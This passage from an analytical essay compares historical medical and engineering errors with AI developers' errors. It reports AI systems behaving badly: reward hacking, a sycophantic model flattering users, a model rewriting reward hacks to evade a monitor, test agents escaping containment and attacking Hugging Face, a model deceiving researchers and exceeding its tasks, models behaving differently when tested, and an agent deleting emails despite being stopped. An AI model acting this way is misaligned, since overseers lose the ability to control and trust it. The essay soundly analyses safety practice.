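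It is also hard to prove that the monitoring standards caused the improvement. The Harvard study found ten serious accidents in 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterward. Even if the standards had made no difference, there was about a one in five chance of seeing one accident or none in the later period. Drugs and training also improved over the same period. A Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Staff with the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but deaths and complications were about equally common in both groups, though the trial was much too small to detect a change in deaths this rare. Anesthesia almost certainly became several times safer, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the safety program.

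Anesthesiologists had several advantages over the surgeons and cardiologists who missed their own errors. When a healthy patient dies during a minor operation, the failure is obvious, and its cause often occurred only minutes earlier. Nobody had a theory that made such deaths seem normal, and insurers lost money on each one. Without those advantages, the same profession did much worse. Jeffrey Lawson had his heart operation without pain relief in 1985, the year Harvard adopted its standards. The safety program counted deaths and brain damage, so it would not have recorded his operation as an accident.

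## Errors made by leading AI developers, and how they came to light

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of some of their own design errors. These are direct evidence of how well the companies' checks work and whether the companies stop when they find something wrong. The accounts are incomplete, because a company can disclose only the errors it has found and decides how much to tell.

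### A reversed sign

In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained a language model on people's ratings of its writing, an early version of the method that now shapes most chatbots. The team included Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who have all since warned about catastrophic risks from AI. In one task the model had to continue a passage in a positive tone. People compared its attempts, and a second model learned to predict their ratings. Training then pushed the language model toward a higher value of

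*r* − *βD*,

where *r* is the predicted rating, *D* measures how far the model's writing has drifted from ordinary text, and *β* sets how heavily drift counts. Without this penalty, a model can earn high predicted ratings with odd strings of words that no person would like.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a routine reorganization of the code reversed the sign of the reward, which combined a score for human preference with a penalty for drifting from the original model's text. The same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled and drift was still penalized. As a result, the model kept writing fluent English while seeking the lowest ratings it could get. Without the second flip, it would have been rewarded for drift and would have produced gibberish. The researchers had told their raters to give very low ratings to sexually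 explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the error only after the run had finished. It did little harm because this was an experiment rather than a product. The researchers suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, so that any rater could halt a training run that was going wrong.

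LeCun argued in 2016 that a disaster would take many stupid mistakes. Here a single bug gave a model the opposite of its intended aim and left its abilities intact. The stakes were tiny, and a team training an important model would presumably have had someone monitoring it, but the case shows that a model can have the wrong aim and still be capable.

In the same experiments, the team also trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and made a less obvious error that didn't involve a bug. Raters preferred one model's summaries to summaries written by people 96 percent of the time for the posts and 84 percent for the articles. Inspection showed that the models had mostly learned to copy. The final versions copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time from posts and 98 percent of the time from articles. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but didn't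 mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to check. Training improved the ratings, which were a surrogate for the quality of the summaries, much as extra heartbeats were a surrogate for the risk of death.

### An update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company wanted the model to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, but the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different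 goals than they want for it".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a tentative explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. So a team can check every design choice separately, find nothing wrong, and still build a flawed system.

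OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. The update did well on the other tests, and the small number of users who were given it seemed to like it. That trial was poor evidence that the update was sound, because a flattering model is likely to please its users. If anything, the good result was slight evidence of sycophancy, which OpenAI should have been looking for.

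Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted its metrics over their impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". The case matters to the competence argument because the company's checks partly detected the error and it went ahead anyway.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as deception, even when the metrics looked good. It had previously used its deception tests mostly to track progress. OpenAI could respond this quickly because anyone who chatted with the model could see the fault, and because the company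 still had the old version.

### Scoring the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is useful as a warning only if training doesn't reward or penalize what it contains. Suppose a model writes that it will cheat on a programming test, and then cheats. If the reward function scores only the finished program, researchers can read the plan and repair the test. If it also scores the reasoning, it may penalize the stated plan to cheat. The model can then get a higher score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing the plan down, in which case the researchers lose their warning and may not know it.

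Anthropic (2025) stated in a December 2025 note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The episodes involved using a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

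Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well, so it was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. But a model has little reason to hide anything when solving mathematics problems. Anthropic also reported errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but wrote that such a standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

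Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier warnings ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. A separate technical error then exposed far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6, under 1 in 10,000, mostly near the end of training. Redwood, a research group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the Opus 4.6 error.

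Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error when it first arose should have taken a few person-hours, and building a process that would have caught most faulty training tasks in advance a couple of person-weeks. It suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8 percent of episodes were exposed, the chance that 100 random ones would include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding the smaller error.

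These estimates come from outsiders with the benefit of hindsight, and somebody has to think of a check before anyone can run it. Redwood says it is speculating wildly about what happened inside Anthropic. It guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure all of them kept the reasoning hidden. It adds that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on the chain of thought, so the lapse may not be typical of how the company handles what it considers essential.

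In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, and mentioned hearing that people there worked hard at it. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. Some of the language models that scored training episodes had been able to read the reasoning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this affected up to 3.8 percent of samples, depending on the model. (RL is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards.) OpenAI found the error by building an automated detector and running it on past training runs. Its staff had evidently been trying to avoid the error, but neither they nor Redwood knew they had failed until they built the detector.

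OpenAI found no clear sign of damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the two main lines of evidence: letting the graders see the reasoning made no measurable difference to their scores, and a measure of how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behavior stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got about the same result.

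Redwood mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. Its remaining concern was about rare events. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand exposed episodes, and the grader had penalized it only in those episodes, the model could have learned to stop mentioning it without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. Redwood put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 percent. OpenAI's staff also thought the example unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

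How worrying the example is depends on how much training it takes to teach a model to hide something. Errors exposed about 1.5 percent of that model's episodes, so one in a thousand of the exposed episodes is 15 per million of all its episodes. Redwood gives ten times that figure, apparently by mistake, and argues that even such a small share might amount to more training than most published experiments on the question have used. That is less certain with the correct figure, and outsiders cannot check whether it holds because OpenAI keeps the total amount of training secret.

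OpenAI showed Redwood a draft before publishing and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood still notes that the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people.

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that technical errors had again exposed the model's reasoning in a small fraction of training episodes. Some of these episodes may have taken place before the company found the earlier fault, so they do not prove that a repair failed. Anthropic published a longer risk report in August. A review of it by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has sections on further exposure of the chain of thought, training a model directly on misaligned behavior, and agents that had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring.

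Both companies understood why they should not score the reasoning, but did it by accident. Halsted's error was different because he correctly applied a wrong theory. Someone who knew the rule could find the companies' error by looking, so better checking can greatly reduce errors of this kind.

### Errors in the checks themselves

Anthropic has found faults in its safety tests as well. One test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, which helps show whether AI could accelerate AI research. In 2026 the company noticed that the test had been running on whatever type of processor was available, so a model's score depended partly on which type it was given. The bug affected every past run, going back at least to Claude Opus 4, a year earlier.

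When Anthropic repeated the test on identical processors, most scores rose. Mythos Preview's speedup went from 42-fold to 61-fold, and Sonnet 4.6's from 22-fold to 36-fold. The original results had therefore mostly understated the models' abilities, which is the dangerous kind of error in a test meant to rule out an ability. The bug didn't change any conclusion, because no correction moved a model across the test's threshold of a fourfold speedup.

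A second fault lasted about as long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic had found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. This led Anthropic to revise its past assessment of the risk that people would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. A safeguard that fails without its makers' knowledge is a design error, even though the harm in this case would come from misuse.

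Anthropic has also measured how well one of its checks works, which is rare. Models in training sometimes find ways to earn a reward without doing the task, as the boat-racing program did, and Anthropic uses a monitoring system to look for such tricks. When Anthropic tested a key part of this system on a set of realistic tricks, the monitor caught about 90 percent of them often enough to flag a severe problem. Researchers then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite the tricks that the monitor reliably caught. After a single attempt, all of them still triggered a severe warning. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and try up to fifty times, about 40 percent no longer did.

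Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. That seems fair, provided Anthropic never does this by accident. The 90 percent figure also applies to known kinds of trick, which are the easiest to test for and probably the easiest to catch.

Everyday use revealed some problems that formal tests had missed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its own staff before anyone else, and later admitted that it had not known at that point how much risk the model posed. The most worrying behavior was discovered during this internal use, and included taking more access than a task required and using destructive shortcuts. The company then added training tasks that penalized such behavior. This is quite good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that limited use reveals problems before wider use. But the first users were the company's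 own engineers, working on its own systems, so even the first stage of use involved fairly important work.

### Test agents that broke into another company

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' skill at computer security tasks. The models got out of the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarizes OpenAI's 37-page investigation. The main part of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test.

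Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. An internal OpenAI tool raised an alarm on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly a day later. This had taken twelve days from the start of the main attack.

Several design choices contributed. The models ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had an impossible task and a lot of time to spend on it. It also conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It has since increased its monitoring of the agents' reasoning and actions and strengthened the isolation of models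 under test.

LeCun called the incident totally preventable, and OpenAI's findings largely support him. But other organizations made related mistakes within weeks. In August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents at outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access for a security exercise, without telling them exactly how they could use it. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the exercise, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another company's. At Irregular, a security firm, a misconfigured test gave models unintended internet access, and one of them attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also acted on the real internet during tests, and considered these cases more serious than the misbehavior it had reported before.

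The institute noticed the activity within three days of starting its test, when security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained it about an hour later. Good monitoring can evidently work, but several expert groups had still underestimated how far the newest agents would go to finish a task. This looks more like a shared error than the accidental scoring does. Each group had designed its test for weaker models, or at least with less caution than the current ones required.

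### A canceled release and two pauses

OpenAI's behavior after the incident is the best evidence that developers stop when they see danger. On August 18 it announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also said that its safety rules were out of date and that it was rewriting them. Axios described the pause as lasting two weeks.

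The second pause was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating all of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Containment had failed again, two months after the Hugging Face incident and after the first round of repairs. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, has them continually test their own containment, and can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

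OpenAI had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) identifies the weakness as alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its makers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI was giving up something valuable, since the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

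OpenAI overruled its testers on GPT-4o because the numbers looked good. Seventeen months later, it let a bad test result block a release, as it had promised to do. That decision was easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could wait for the next version. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The pauses lasted about two weeks each, and no developer has yet been known to give up its only competitive model or stop for a year.

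Developers have also been more open about their mistakes than most of the doctors in earlier cases. Semmelweis left his best results unpublished for more than a decade. Anthropic reported its chain-of-thought error in the same month that it announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave two outside groups, Redwood and the evaluator METR, about 1,300 records of its agents' actions and reasoning during the Hugging Face attack, and the groups published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI limited their study to one week of July, although the events leading up to the break-in had begun in May. Disclosure also helps rival companies learn what to look for. Any developer that knew about the problem could build a tool like OpenAI's detector for scored reasoning.

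### Which errors lasted longest

The time it took to discover these errors varied from hours to about a year.

| Error | Time before discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign (OpenAI, 2019) | One training run | Researchers looked at the finished model |
| Flattery in GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About three days | Users' reactions and monitoring |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Twelve days | The victim's announcement, then an internal alarm |
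| Scored reasoning (Anthropic) | Training of three models | Anthropic's staff |
| Scored reasoning (OpenAI) | Several released models | A new automated detector |
| Gap in classifiers (Anthropic) | Eleven months | Anthropic's staff |
| Faulty speed test (Anthropic) | About a year | Anthropic's staff |

Errors that spoiled a model's output came to light quickly because users noticed them, but errors in tests and safeguards lasted much longer. A model whose reasoning was scored during training still writes good programs, and few customers complain that a safety filter has let something through. Developers learn that such a check is broken only if someone tests the check itself. That is a problem for the competence argument, which relies on these tests to find the errors that matter most.

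None of these errors was catastrophic. The reversed sign ruined an experiment, the flattering model misled some users for a few days, and Hugging Face recovered. The developers found each error while they could still fix it and usually published what they had learned. This counts in their favor, but it is weak evidence about more powerful systems. Redwood Research judges that models are not yet capable enough for their misalignment to pose a catastrophic risk directly. If that is right, careless developers would have avoided catastrophe so far just as surely as careful ones, so the absence of catastrophe is almost no evidence of care (the likelihood ratio is about 1). An airline's clean record is stronger evidence because any of its flights could have crashed.

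The errors are not good evidence that a catastrophe is likely, either. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post, cites the reversed sign and other blunders as signs of an incompetent industry. In one, an AI agent deleted the emails of a director of alignment at Meta while she tried to stop it. But a list of blunders doesn't give an error rate. Training a frontier model involves a great many decisions, and no company has published how many it checked and found to be right. Skilled developers who made these errors may also take more care when more is at stake, as pilots do during a landing.

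The errors rule out the strongest version of the competence argument, in which developers this skilled hardly ever make serious mistakes in building or testing their models. They made several such mistakes in about eighteen months, and made at least one of them repeatedly. Redwood Research expects these lapses to become more common as companies hand over more of the work to AI, which may miss problems that nobody has trained it to look for. Automated detectors like OpenAI's help counteract this trend, but somebody first has to know what they should detect.

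## How far the medical record applies to AI development

AI development differs from medicine in several ways, some of which make a long-lasting error less likely and others more likely or more dangerous. For example, AI developers can come close to rerunning a model's development without a particular intervention, whereas a doctor can never rerun a patient's life without the treatment.

### What developers can do that doctors could not

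A developer can make two identical copies of a model, change one thing in one of them, and compare the two, whereas medical researchers rely on random assignment to make two groups of patients roughly alike. Developers can also repeat the training, as OpenAI did to see what effect its accidental scoring of the chain of thought had.

Testing an AI model is also quicker and easier than testing a drug. CAST needed more than a thousand patients and nearly two years, but a developer can give a model ten thousand tasks overnight. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. A model that passes all ten thousand therefore probably fails less than 3 times in 10,000. Few drug trials can set such a tight limit, but a model given ten million tasks a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

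This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, warns that tests often fail to predict how models perform in real use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that some test results are inflated and some test environments differ too much from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which Google seemingly never tried on historical figures before releasing it.

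AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the same report, notes that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly. Medicine has no equivalent of this further problem, because a heart drug has the same effect on a patient in a trial as on one outside it. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, ten thousand passes are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

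Developers can also look inside a model. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a major advantage over a deceptive system, though they say its value depends on how the system is designed and how much researchers invest in methods for inspecting it. Developers can read every parameter of a model, which no doctor can do with a brain, but they can explain only part of what the parameters do. The pathologists who condemned healthy thymus glands examined them directly and still misjudged them because they had the wrong idea of what a normal one looked like.

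AI can help find errors. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 10 percent of serious errors. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of serious errors get past both. But if the AI misses half of the errors that the human misses, perhaps because it learned from the same people and textbooks, 5 percent get past both. A second reviewer is still worth having, but developers need to measure how often it misses the same errors they do.

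AI developers have a clearer advantage in how quickly they can correct a mistake. Thousands of doctors prescribed DES, and ending its use meant convincing each of them that it was useless. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a company can withdraw a faulty model from every user within a day, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But a fault also reaches every user at once, which makes it harder to spot by comparing users. An observant doctor could at least compare hospitals that anesthetized newborns with hospitals that did not.

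### Whether self-interest makes developers careful

Most doctors did not take the treatments they prescribed, but AI developers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. That seems like a reason to expect them to be especially careful, but only about dangers they believe in. Guy Patin, the Paris dean who praised bloodletting, for example, had himself bled seven times.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Making Sense of the Death Race* that inventors have often harmed themselves, and they give four main examples. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury while practicing alchemy. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the gasoline additive he insisted was safe. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, produced work that others used to dispute the link between cigarettes and lung cancer, and he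 died of colon cancer.

Only Valier clearly died of the danger that the example describes. Midgley was strangled in 1944 by a rope-and-pulley device he had invented to lift himself out of bed, not killed by leaded gasoline. Historians disagree about how much mercury contributed to Newton's breakdown in 1693, from which he recovered. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are unsure whether smoking caused Fisher's colon cancer. They say that colon cancer is 39 percent more common in long-term smokers, which would make smoking the cause of about 28 percent of those smokers' cases (0.39/1.39). The examples show that brilliant people sometimes take deadly risks or talk themselves out of seeing them, but four anecdotes from three centuries can't show how often they do.

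Developers' incentives are a better reason for doubt. Suppose the head of a company puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone at 20 percent if the company stays in the race and 19 percent if it drops out, because its rivals would carry on. Staying in adds only one percentage point to that person's own risk of death, and it may bring great wealth and some influence over the outcome. A self-interested executive might therefore stay in, even though the added risk amounts to an expected 80 million deaths among the world's eight billion people.

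Some developers believe that AI will be built whether or not they build it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years before starting an AI company, as saying in 2025 that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He added that even if the result was bad, he would like to be alive to see it. Self-interest gives developers a strong reason to fix a danger that they can see and that they alone control, but it is a weaker safeguard when they think somebody else will build the system anyway.

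### Projects that allow only one try

The difference that counts most heavily against AI developers is that doctors could correct their mistakes. They learned that a practice was harmful by studying the patients it had harmed, and later patients benefited. A catastrophic error in AI would leave nobody able to study what went wrong and correct it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about artificial superintelligence (ASI) for two decades, develops this point in an essay on engineering projects that allow only one try. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) draws its main examples from space flight. Engineers can't reach a space probe to repair it by hand, so they prepare for years, and some probes fail anyway.

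Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. By 1982 its batteries were wearing out, and engineers on Earth sent it new instructions for charging them. They never heard from it again. Yudkowsky writes that the update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the lander's antenna, which made it impossible to send a correction. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, confirms that contact ended after a set of battery commands, and explains why the antenna mattered so much. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed. The other worked only through an antenna that had to point at Earth, rather than at an orbiter as Yudkowsky has it. After several months of trying, the engineers concluded that they probably could not restore contact, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983). (JPL is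 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions.)

If Yudkowsky is right about the cause, the error destroyed the means of correcting errors. AI developers who plan to correct a powerful model by retraining it or shutting it down face the same difficulty, because the plan fails if the fault makes the model resist correction. But Viking 1 is an odd example of failure, since it was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, it worked, and it kept working for six years after its main mission ended.

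Mars Observer is a stronger case. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994) says that an independent board considered 60 possible explanations. The board found no conclusive proof, but thought the most likely cause was that oxidizer had leaked through valves during the eleven-month flight, mixed with fuel in the pipes and burst them. NASA had originally planned to pressurize the tanks five days after launch, and the valves were meant for that schedule. In February 1992 managers postponed pressurization until the spacecraft neared Mars, because pressurizing early had caused problems on other spacecraft.

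Yudkowsky says the explosion happened when the engine restarted. JPL's *Potential causes of the loss of Mars Observer identified* places the loss three days before the planned engine burn, while the tanks were being pressurized, and lists other possible causes, such as a faulty pressure regulator. The corrected account supports his argument better because, if the board was right, the managers exposed the valves to conditions nobody had designed them for by applying a lesson from earlier missions. The board also criticized NASA for relying too much on hardware and procedures from fundamentally different missions.

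Two failures are weak evidence of how often careful engineers succeed. By 2026 NASA had sent ten landers to Mars and nine had arrived safely, not counting two small probes lost with the one that failed. That record is impressive for machines that nobody could repair, but it would be unacceptable for a project whose failure would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky thinks AI is much harder than space flight, because NASA knew the relevant physics and AI developers do not know how their models think. He also argues that tests on weak models can't show how a strong one will behave, because a weak model that reasons well will notice that it can't overpower people and so has no reason to try. He compares this to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. Suppose an honest person repays the ten dollars 99 percent of the time, and a thief waiting for a better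 opportunity repays it 95 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so repayment is almost no evidence of honesty.

The usual reply is that developers will have many earlier tries. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier writes that most people working on the problem expect AI to become smarter while staying similar enough to today's models for current research to be useful. Collier argues that continuous progress would give people "more than one shot at the goal". Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that a sudden leap is likely, and Collier thinks they hardly try to in their book.

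Yudkowsky answers that a process can be gradual and still allow no second attempt. In 1940 the German army crossed into France one battalion after another, but France did not have time to rebuild its border defenses between the first battalion and the last. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, likewise says that the single attempt is the first misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world, however slowly developers approach it. Collier responded that the real disagreement was whether gradual progress gives people more than one attempt, and claimed only that it might.

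Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, says a critical try arrives when an AI could take over if it chose to, so that everyone's safety depends on its not wanting to. He thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from ever reaching that position by keeping power spread out and defenses strong. Preventing a group of AI systems from reaching it together is harder, because people will probably rely on some powerful systems to restrain others. He adds that a critical try need not be dangerous. For example, drinking from a new bottle of water is a good bet, even though your life depends on its not being poisoned.

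People sometimes succeed at something difficult the first time, and Carlsmith's example is the moon landing. NASA managed it by rehearsing. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 flew to within about 15 kilometers of the moon's surface and came back. The rehearsal was informative because the moon's gravity didn't depend on whether the astronauts meant to land. AI developers need a similarly realistic test that the model doesn't recognize as a test, because it might behave differently if it did.

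There may also be several critical tries, since companies will keep building stronger systems. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this point in a comment below Yudkowsky's essay. If each of two tries has an independent one in three chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 56 percent. Another reader of the essay adds that failure is certain eventually unless the risk falls quickly enough from one try to the next. This is correct, but failure may still take many tries. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each time, the total risk never exceeds about 19 percent. If it falls more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original 10 percent, failure is certain eventually, but the total risk takes more than 500 tries to reach 50 percent.

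### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Both sides agree that people can learn something from weaker models. The alignment researcher Sam Marks, replying to Yudkowsky's essay, calls the disagreement quantitative. He expects work on weaker systems to reduce the risk substantially, by an amount that depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the systems are to stronger ones. Yudkowsky's analogies show that earlier experience can be insufficient, but they can't show how much of it will carry over in AI.

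Researchers could measure part of this now by using earlier models to predict how a new model will behave in untested situations, publishing the predictions before the new model is ready, and later counting how many were wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face and the similar incidents that followed count as wrong predictions, because several expert groups had underestimated what the newest agents would do.

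A failed prediction would be stronger evidence than a successful one. Suppose predictions about ordinary models succeed 90 percent of the time if lessons carry over to superintelligence, and 60 percent of the time if the lessons will break down at the last step. A success then favors the optimists by only 1.5 to 1, while a failure favors Yudkowsky by 4 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is real because Yudkowsky's theory allows for many successes before the disaster. His theory is therefore hard to refute, but that doesn't make it wrong.

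Another useful experiment is to plant a flaw and see whether people can find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This measures a detection rate directly, though only for one flaw that the investigators knew was there. Researchers could repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, mixing in sound ones, to see whether the rate is rising or falling.

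The pace of development also matters, because an earlier attempt helps developers only if they learn its results before the next one. Two of the faults that Anthropic found in its own checks had lasted about a year. If a company trains a stronger model every four months, a fault that takes a year to find will affect about three generations of models. So gradual progress supports Collier's reply only if developers find errors faster than they build successors.

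### Whether engineering is a better comparison

Doctors treat bodies that nobody designed, whereas AI developers build their own systems, so engineering may be a fairer reference class than medicine. Its record is also much better. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilization-scale disaster is at least ten thousand times higher than that target.

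Bridge engineers can aim that high because they understand steel and concrete and have learned from the collapse of many earlier bridges. A trained model is in some ways closer to a patient than to a bridge. Its makers know how they trained it, but they have to examine it to find out what it does. Collier warns against concluding too much from this, since today's models learn from human writing and their misbehavior has so far been quite easy to understand.

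The safety record of aviation, Pinker and LeCun's favorite example, depends on the period examined. The British Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its makers put a section of the cabin through more than 16,000 simulated flights, but in 1954 two Comets broke apart in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights, killing 56 people. Investigators found that cracks had spread through the metal of the cabin. The engineers were skilled and had run the right kind of test, but the section they tested was unrepresentative. They had earlier subjected it to unusually high pressure, which happened to strengthen it, so it lasted much longer than the cabins in service.

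Aircraft manufacturers learned from the Comet and many later crashes, and flying became very safe. But even this mature industry can still make fatal design errors. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia because a new control program, relying on a single faulty sensor, kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had designed the plane in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Airlines went on flying it until a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. By then the engineers had known about the program's role for months, so the failure was not only in the design but also in not grounding the plane sooner.

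The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo is closer to frontier AI in one respect, because some of the world's best physicists were building a new kind of device. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that scientists expected the March 1, 1954 test to yield 6 to 7 megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

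Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that a common explanation of the mistake is false. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and many histories say the physicists overlooked that the more common one, lithium-7, produces extra fuel when fast neutrons hit it. The physicists had barely studied this reaction, and estimates of how readily it occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Bates and Chadwick simulated the test with modern computer codes at Los Alamos, lithium-7 added little to the explosion. A second weapons laboratory, Livermore, got similar results with its own codes.

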